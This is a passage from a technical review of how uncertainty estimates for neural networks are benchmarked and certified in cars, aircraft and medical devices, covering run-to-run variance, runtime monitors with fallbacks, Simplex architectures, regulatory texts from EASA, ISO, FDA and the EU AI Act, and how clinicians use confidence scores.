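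More training data did not always reduce the deviation, which was largest at 500 examples on the robot-arm data and at 100 on the bicycle data, but had fallen to a few per cent on both by 2,000. The likely cause is the usual loss for learning a variance. Under this loss, a network can reduce the penalty for a bad prediction by predicting a large variance, and the error then has little effect on training. A modified loss removed most of the irregularity. Four classification data sets showed no such peaks, so an image classifier may be less prone to this problem.

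The number of runs needed follows from these deviations. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so

runs = (typical deviation of one run / tolerated deviation)²

| Case | Deviation of one run | Runs for a typical error of 10% | Runs to be within 10% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, bicycle hire, worst size | 16.7% | 3 | 11 |
| Single network, robot arm, worst size | 40.4% | 17 | 63 |
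| Single network, bicycle hire, worst size | 93.6% | 88 | 337 |

The number of runs needed varies by method, so a sensible procedure is to start with about five, calculate the spread, and add runs where it is large. Separating two close methods can take more. In Zhan and colleagues' synthetic test with 50 examples, dropout averaged 0.192 and the ensemble 0.206, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017. With that much spread, it would take about 21 independent runs of each method to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

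Results on large image collections vary less between runs. With three runs, Hofman and colleagues can show that evidential networks perform worse than the other methods on ImageNet, but they can't tell whether the Laplace approximation (0.821) or the deep ensemble (0.820) is better on images very unlike the training data. Their ImageNet networks also all started from the same pretrained weights, so the reported spread excludes any variation from pretraining.

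### A specification for safety use

A benchmark for a speed-sign reader, for example, should start with a written description of the operating conditions in which the uncertainty estimate has to work: the countries, road types, speeds, cameras, weather and light. The description should also state what the benchmark leaves out. Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 34% did so.

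The test data should include real shifts, such as a new camera, winter conditions, and a country absent from the training data. Simulated fog can supplement real fog, but the organisers should report results for the two separately. They should also assign each drive entirely to training or testing, for the same reason that Christensen and colleagues kept each patient's slices together.

Rare dangerous cases need to be collected separately. If fog affects 0.5% of signs, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 50 foggy ones, too few to compare methods. The organisers could collect 2,000 foggy signs and weight the results by how often fog occurs. If confident errors occur on 0.1% of clear signs and 4% of foggy ones, the weighted rate is 0.12%. An unweighted average over equal numbers of clear and foggy signs would be about 2%, which greatly overstates the rate on real roads. The report should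 include both the weighted rate and the rate in fog, along with the rate for every other named group, including combinations such as foggy nights. Even 2,000 foggy signs without a confident error would show only that the rate in fog is below about 0.15%, so a good result cannot replace the much larger test that a safety target may require.

Some errors are also worse than others, but a simple error count gives them equal weight. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks in their review relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and that only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. The organisers should set the penalty for each kind of error before anyone submits a method.

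Each result needs an interval that accounts for randomness in both the choice of test signs and the training. Suppose one method makes 50 confident errors on 10,000 signs and another makes 30. If the errors are independent, the difference is just large enough to be convincing. On 1,000 signs the counts would be about five and three, too few to tell the methods apart. To measure the variation from training, participants should repeat the whole procedure with new starting weights, and with new training samples where data are scarce.

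The comparison should also give every method the same resources. Part of an ensemble's advantage comes from higher accuracy. Hofman and colleagues saw this in experiments that used networks to select images for people to label. Ensembles did well on CIFAR-10 even when the images were selected at random, so their uncertainty explained little of the gain. A fair test would compare a five-member ensemble with a single network given five times the usual computation, with the same number of tuning attempts for each.

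The benchmark should treat latency as a pass-or-fail condition, measured on the hardware the car will carry. The slowest responses matter more than the average. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 1 metre in 40 milliseconds and almost 6 metres in 200. If 99 readings in 100 take 40 milliseconds and one takes 200, the average is still only about 42.

### One common benchmark or one per sector

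The evidence is weak that a single benchmark's ranking of methods would hold across all sectors, although one shared benchmark would be cheaper and attract more methods. In Mucsányi and colleagues' experiments, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differed substantially for nine of the 13 tasks, although both datasets are collections of everyday photographs. In Hofman and colleagues' test on unfamiliar images similar to the training data, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty nearly matched the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, at 0.899 against 0.901, but trailed it by ten points on ImageNet. Eye scans and radar signals differ from photographs far more than these two collections differ from each other.

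The tasks also differ. A clinic can send a doubtful scan to a specialist the next day, while a self-driving car must react within a fraction of a second. In machine prognostics, which predicts how long a component will last, an overestimate is usually worse than an underestimate. Data on true lifetimes is also scarce, because operators rarely let an expensive machine run until it fails.

Separate benchmarks also have drawbacks. A small field may lack the specialists to label its data or the money to maintain a test server, and if every field writes its own rules, nobody can tell whether a method failed because of the data or the procedure. The best arrangement is to share the software, the rules for training runs and computing budgets, and the format of the results, while each sector supplies its own data, groups and costs. A common set of photographs can still be used for initial screening.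 Evidential networks did poorly on both image collections in Hofman and colleagues' tests of unfamiliar inputs, a good reason to require strong evidence before trying one in a car. But the choice among the leading methods should depend on the sector's own data.

### Tuning to the test

A public test set loses value as people use it. Suppose 100 methods all have a true error rate of 1%, and their errors on 10,000 test images are independent. By luck alone, the best will have a measured error rate of about 0.75%. Its developers will report that it cut errors by a quarter, but its expected error rate on new images will still be 1%.

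Deliberate tuning has a larger effect. The Mahalanobis method did best in Mucsányi and colleagues' test on corrupted images, but it was also the only method whose developers had tuned it on those corruptions at that strength. When the corruptions were one step stronger, it lost that advantage. A detector that a carmaker tunes on the benchmark's fog may likewise lose its advantage in freezing drizzle.

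Organisers usually protect a benchmark by keeping the test labels on a server and limiting how often each team can submit. For safety use, they should also hold back all the data from some conditions, such as one city and one type of camera, so that nobody can tune to them. Secrecy makes methods harder to improve, because engineers learn most from looking at the images on which a method failed. The organisers can therefore publish part of the data, and release each hidden set once a new one has replaced it. They also need to check the hidden images by hand. All 5,879 images in NINCO, one of the collections that Hofman and colleagues used, were inspected because earlier sets of "unfamiliar" pictures for ImageNet contained objects from its 1,000 familiar classes, and a detector would have lost points for correctly recognising them.

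## Getting an uncertainty method accepted in aircraft, cars and medical devices

Even with a good benchmark result, a regulator has to decide whether the whole car, aircraft or medical device is safe enough. To show that it is, developers usually present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor then looks for gaps in the argument.

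### The place of the estimate in a safety case

Suppose the top claim for the speed-sign reader is that misread signs cause at most one serious accident in ten million hours of driving. Showing that the network is well calibrated does little to support this claim, because a calibrated network can still make too many confident errors. The uncertainty estimate has to support narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption an assessor is likely to attack |
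|---|---|---|
| At most one sign in 20,000 gets a confident misreading | An error-free test on 60,000 different signs, with separate results for snow and fog | The test signs resemble the signs the cars will pass |
| The car notices when it leaves the tested conditions | Trials in winter and in a country absent from the training data | Every dangerous change affects something the monitor measures |
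| The car stays safe after a handover | Trials of the fallback in the conditions that trigger handovers | Snow does not disable the fallback as well |
| These claims remain true after release | Logs, and human labels for a random sample of signs | The labels arrive before much harm is done |

An assessor can most easily challenge the assumption that the test signs resemble those the car will encounter on the road. Conformal prediction is open to the same challenge because its guarantee also depends on that resemblance. The assessor can ask which camera took the pictures, in which months, and who decided what to leave out. The developer's best reply is a sampling plan written before the test, with drives chosen at random from the roads where the car will operate.

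*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria, bases a certification scheme on this point. The scheme combines a statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and tests on independently sampled data.

### Missed alarms, false alarms and a fallback that can fail

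A runtime monitor checks a network while it is operating and triggers the handover to a fallback. Both the monitor and the fallback can fail. Let

- e be the probability that the network's answer is dangerously wrong,
- m the share of those errors that the monitor misses,
- a the share of acceptable answers that trigger a false alarm,
- g₁ the probability that the fallback fails after a justified alarm, and
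- g₂ the probability that it fails after a false alarm.

The probability of failure per decision is then

F = e·m + e·(1 − m)·g₁ + (1 − e)·a·g₂

The term e·m is the remaining error rate. The other two terms account for failures of the fallback. The table gives failures per million decisions at three alarm thresholds, assuming the network is dangerously wrong 1% of the time and the fallback fails once in 1,000 handovers of either kind.

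| Threshold | Missed alarms (m) | False alarms (a) | Failures from missed alarms | Fallback failures after justified alarms | Fallback failures after false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5% | 2% | 500 | 10 | 20 | 529 |
| Medium | 1% | 8% | 100 | 10 | 79 | 189 |
| Strict | 0.5% | 20% | 50 | 10 | 198 | 258 |

The strict threshold halves confident errors compared with the medium one, but it is less safe because it sends so many correct answers to a fallback that sometimes fails. A developer who reports only the remaining error rate would wrongly choose the strict threshold.

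These figures assume that the fallback is equally reliable whether or not the network is wrong. Suppose the network's errors occur mostly in fog, where the fallback fails in 5% of handovers. With the medium threshold, fallback failures after justified alarms rise from 10 to 495 per million, and the total rises from 189 to 674. Tests of the fallback in ordinary driving would not reveal this increase.

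The developer therefore has to run the network and the fallback on the same cases and count how often both fail. If each fails 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail in about three of 30,000 cases. If one in ten of the network's failures coincides with a fallback failure, the count will be about 30. A test of this size can expose strong dependence, but it cannot rule out weak dependence or dependence that appears only in weather missing from the test.

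### A fallback that engineers can verify

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered, reduces the need for uncertainty estimates. It pairs a complex controller with a simple one whose behaviour engineers can prove correct, and switches to the simple one when the system approaches an unsafe state. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) extends Perception Simplex, an earlier version for self-driving cars.

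In Perception Simplex, a neural network drives the car while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with a laser scanner and a classical algorithm. An earlier proof shows that this algorithm detects every obstacle of height y at distance x for which

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. This gives a maximum safe speed. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, so the safety layer is certain to detect an obstacle 0.7 metres high at 50 metres. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs exactly 50 metres to stop from 72 kilometres an hour. Below that speed it will stop in time even if the network never sees the obstacle.

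The safety argument of Bansal and colleagues has four steps.

1. The car starts in a state from which it can brake safely, and safe braking always leads to another such state.
2. The safety layer checks each action that the network proposes and approves it only if it meets the safety constraints.
3. If the action fails the check, the safety layer sends the constraints to the network, which may propose a new action.
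4. If the new action also fails, the safety layer brakes.

Every action the car takes therefore either has passed the check or is the safe braking. The proof requires no assumption about the network and uses no uncertainty estimate. For this one hazard, it sets both m and g₁ to zero.

The guarantee assumes that the check is correct, the sensors work, and every obstacle is either standing still or moving away from the car. Bansal and colleagues therefore consider it applicable to motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. An assessor would reject the same argument for a street where a child could run into the road. The safety layer detects only that an obstacle exists, so it does not protect against a misread speed limit. For such hazards, the car still depends on an uncertainty estimate or some other safeguard.

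The other drawback is unnecessary braking. Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may stop for a parked car in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* lets the safety layer use the network's lane detection. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator by making the network ignore an obstacle, with ten runs for each combination of design and scenario. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the network alone hit it in every run, while both designs with a safety layer always stopped in time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car hit it, but the car finished its route in 100% of runs with the network alone, 10% with Perception Simplex and 70% with the design that uses lane information. In a separate simulator, where the planner could respond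 to the safety layer's constraints, the car got past an obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs.

Ten runs without a collision would, by themselves, only show a collision rate below about 26% at 95% confidence, so the safety claim rests on the proof. The proof covers cases in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. Bansal and colleagues also calculate what happens when both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to a wrong driving decision, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of a wrong decision is then

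- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for the network alone,
- f₁ for Perception Simplex, and
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex.

With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 92%, 20% and 56%. The added risk in this example is 36 percentage points, though the paper describes it as marginal. It is small overall only if lane and obstacle detection rarely fail together.

The paper's independence condition does not ensure that two functions fail independently. It requires only that neither function's output feed into the other, directly or through other functions. Low sun can still cause both to fail, and in an end-to-end network like the one tested, both outputs may come from the same internal layers. The paper argues that a car without correct lane detection is unsafe anyway. That is true of a car drifting out of its lane, but a safety layer that ignores lanes would still brake for an obstacle.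 An assessor should ask for the measured rate of joint failures before accepting the faster design.

### What aviation regulators ask

The most detailed official text on uncertainty is Issue 2 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It is guidance for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and it lists objectives with "anticipated" means of meeting them.

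Several objectives apply directly to uncertainty estimates. The system should indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on measurements or on a quantified uncertainty. It should monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified operating conditions, in range and distribution, and whether its confidence stays within specified limits. The developer should also ensure that the monitoring results are recorded. The paper does not prescribe a method, so softmax confidence, an ensemble or a conformal set could all qualify if the evidence is good enough.

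EASA also asks developers to list the sources of uncertainty and label each one aleatoric or epistemic. It asks them to reduce aleatoric uncertainty as far as practicable and assess its effect on the whole system. They should address epistemic uncertainty through the quality of the data and the training process. Many methods cannot separate the two types in their outputs, but developers can still label the sources. An engineer can list sensor noise and missing winter data as different sources without an algorithm that tells them apart for each image.

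A further objective requires a kind of guarantee. The developer should provide a generalisation bound, a limit on the gap between the error during development and the error in operation. One formula in the concept paper is

gap < √( [d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n )

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension of the family of models, a measure of its flexibility. With a VC dimension of one million and ten million training examples, the bound is about 55 percentage points. Bringing it down to one point would take over 100 billion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and suggests bounds from the test data instead. For a finished network, about 18,000 independent test images are enough to estimate the average error to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

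Each bound limits only the average error. EASA says the safety assessment should account for this, and that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis needs further investigation. The developer should therefore also examine the conditions in which errors are most frequent, and restrict the system's use or add safeguards there.

In its concept paper, EASA accepts a monitor with a traditional backup system as a way to reduce the risk that remains when developers cannot fully explain or assure a network. Developers must still complete the safety assessment. When they duplicate a function for reliability, EASA asks them to confirm that the separate parts have uncorrelated errors, which is the joint test of network and fallback described above.

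EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in use, which could affect methods that adapt to changing data. Adaptive conformal inference does not change the network, but it adjusts its own error level after every case. A developer would have to persuade EASA that this is not learning, or recalibrate on the ground and seek approval for the change. Recalibrating on the ground fits EASA's concept paper better, because the paper already asks developers to collect data in service and set thresholds for detecting a shift.

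The guidance is on its way to becoming regulation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal that responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to the agency's paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would set requirements for specific areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and advanced automation in which the human may be absent during operation.

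Industry is writing its own standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides from SAE International (2025), the American partner, gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's own list gave 31 December 2026. The draft is a process standard, meaning it governs how a company develops and checks a system.

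High accuracy will not be enough under any of these texts. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that engineers have to identify when a model's confidence falls and show that these limits do not create an unacceptable risk.

### Road vehicles and medical devices

For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera misreading a sign in low sun. In 2021, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* found that the preliminary version offered no strict criteria for uncertainty or unfamiliar inputs. Under the full standard, published in 2022, manufacturers must set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and show that the vehicle meets it, but they can decide whether to include an uncertainty estimate in the evidence.

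ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same approach to AI components and calls for an assurance argument that covers the data, the training and the period after release. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, gives the safety case the most central role. It lists hazards and weaknesses that the case must address and requires independent assessment, but sets no performance threshold. A manufacturer could satisfy it with a conformal method, an ensemble or neither, so the quality of the result depends heavily on the assessor.

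In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and give results for relevant groups of patients. These intervals describe the uncertainty in a device's average accuracy, so a manufacturer can meet the recommendation without any uncertainty estimate for individual scans. For example, a device with a sensitivity of 92% and an interval from 90% to 94% may give no indication of which patients it will get wrong.

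Separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, helps manufacturers keep a method calibrated. It lets them describe planned changes in advance and then make them without a new application for each. Such a plan could specify how to recalibrate a threshold on a hospital's own scans, how many labelled cases this takes, and which result would stop the update.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. It does not define an appropriate level or require an uncertainty estimate, so what providers must do will depend largely on the technical standards that support the Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these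 duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

| Text | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, March 2024 | A confidence output, runtime monitoring, tests, and a bound on average error |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules; comments closed in March 2026 | Specifications to match the AI Act's requirements |
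| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft in 2025, with publication planned for 2026 | A documented development and verification process |
| ISO 21448 | Standard, 2022 | Analysis and tests against the manufacturer's own risk criterion |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification, 2024 | An assurance argument with supporting tests |
| UL 4600 | Standard, third edition 2023 | A safety case and independent assessment |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft issued January 2025 | Tests with confidence intervals and results by patient group |
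| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties for devices start later | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, with stated measures |

Only the EASA concept paper calls for anything like a mathematical guarantee, and that guarantee concerns the network's average error. None of the texts in force requires a proof that the uncertainty estimate itself is correct. A developer who has such a proof can use it as evidence, but the assessor will still want tests under the conditions of use.

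### Lung cancer slides, railway signals and runways

TRUECAM, a wrapper for networks that classify lung cancer from microscope slides, is one of the most complete attempts to add such evidence to an existing medical system. Its developers at Vanderbilt and in Hong Kong published it in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026. According to Technology Networks' *New Framework Renders AI Trustworthy for Cancer Subtyping*, its main functions are to identify slides outside the network's scope, remove uninformative regions such as normal or badly stained tissue, and leave difficult cases to a pathologist.

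According to an earlier version of the paper, a distance-aware last layer of the SNGP type detects unfamiliar slides, a filter discards image tiles on which the network is ambiguous, and conformal prediction controls the error rate. Each part covers a weakness of another. SNGP can detect a slide of the wrong organ, which conformal prediction does not protect against, and conformal prediction provides the coverage guarantee that SNGP lacks.

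The team tested the wrapper on a widely used network design for this task and four general pathology models. The slides came from two research consortia, a collection of out-of-scope images, and real cases from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong. According to Technology Networks, the team reports that error rates reliably met preset targets and that the method also worked on cancers of other organs.

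A prediction set that contains both cancer types cannot be wrong if the patient has one of them, so all the errors fall on the slides that the system decides alone. The error rate on those slides is therefore higher than the overall rate, to which the target applies. A hospital should ask for that higher rate and the share of slides referred, and for both figures on slides from its own laboratory.

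In 2023, Léo Andéol and colleagues used conformal prediction to locate railway signals in pictures taken from the train driver's position, and in 2025 Alya Zouzou and colleagues did the same for runways seen from an approaching aircraft. A detector draws a box around the object, and calibration enlarges the box so that it contains the whole object with a chosen probability.

The simplest procedure calibrates each side of the box separately. For every calibration image, the developer measures how far the true edge lies outside the predicted one. For the box to contain the whole runway in 90% of cases, each of the four margins can fail in at most 2.5% of cases, which requires at least 39 calibration images. Allowing only one failure in 20,000 cases requires at least 79,999 images. If each pixel covers 0.01 degrees, a margin of four pixels is about 2 metres at a distance of 3 kilometres.

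This guarantee applies only to objects that the detector finds. If the detector misses 2% of runways and the enlarged boxes contain 90% of the others, the system encloses about 88% of all runways. Missing a railway signal completely is more dangerous than failing to enclose all of it, so the safety case needs a separate limit on missed signals. The developer should count approaches, not frames, in the calibration data, as with repeated frames of one road sign.

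AIN (2024) describes an aircraft product that already includes such estimates, a visual landing system from Daedalean. It tracks a runway with a forward-looking camera and shows the pilot the aircraft's deviation from the approach path, with flags for uncertainty and validity. The system is intended for hard runways in daylight and good visibility. These narrow conditions make the exchangeability assumption much easier to defend than for a car that drives all year.

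### What people do with an uncertainty estimate

In both medicine and aviation, the fallback is often a person, so g₁ depends on how people respond to the estimate. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. In its concept paper, the agency expects that as AI systems take on more of the work, users will become more likely to accept a wrong output without checking it.

Suppose a network makes 50 errors on 1,000 scans, and doctors who check every scan without uncertainty scores catch 35 of them, leaving 15. The hospital then adds a score that flags 40 of the 50 errors, and the doctors catch 36 of those. If they check the unflagged scans as carefully as before, they also catch seven of the other ten errors, so seven of the 50 remain. If they stop checking unflagged scans, 14 remain, only one fewer than without the score.

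In experiments, a network's help can make doctors' diagnoses more accurate, as long as the network is good. In 2020, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues asked 302 people, most of them doctors, to diagnose pictures of skin lesions with and without help from a network. When the network showed its probabilities for all the possible diagnoses, participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the least experienced gained most. But when the researchers made the network give wrong advice, it misled even the experts. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the uncertainty information, because the probabilities also revealed the diagnosis the network rated most likely.

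Two experiments from 2024 come closer to isolating it, though with ordinary participants. In a randomised trial, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage, evidently because the variable size helped. Dongping Zhang and colleagues found that prediction sets helped most on unfamiliar images, especially when the sets were small. On easy images, they were no better than showing the network's best guess, and sometimes worse.

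The confidence score can also be used to decide who makes the diagnosis, so that nobody has to interpret it. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested this in 2023 on past breast-screening cases from the United Kingdom. Their system learned when to accept a network's reading and when to defer to clinicians. Compared with the usual two readers and an arbiter, it produced 25% fewer false alarms with the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. However, the clinicians had read these cases without a system choosing which ones they saw. In a working clinic, they would receive a much higher proportion of difficult scans, and a trial would have to measure whether they still read scans as accurately.
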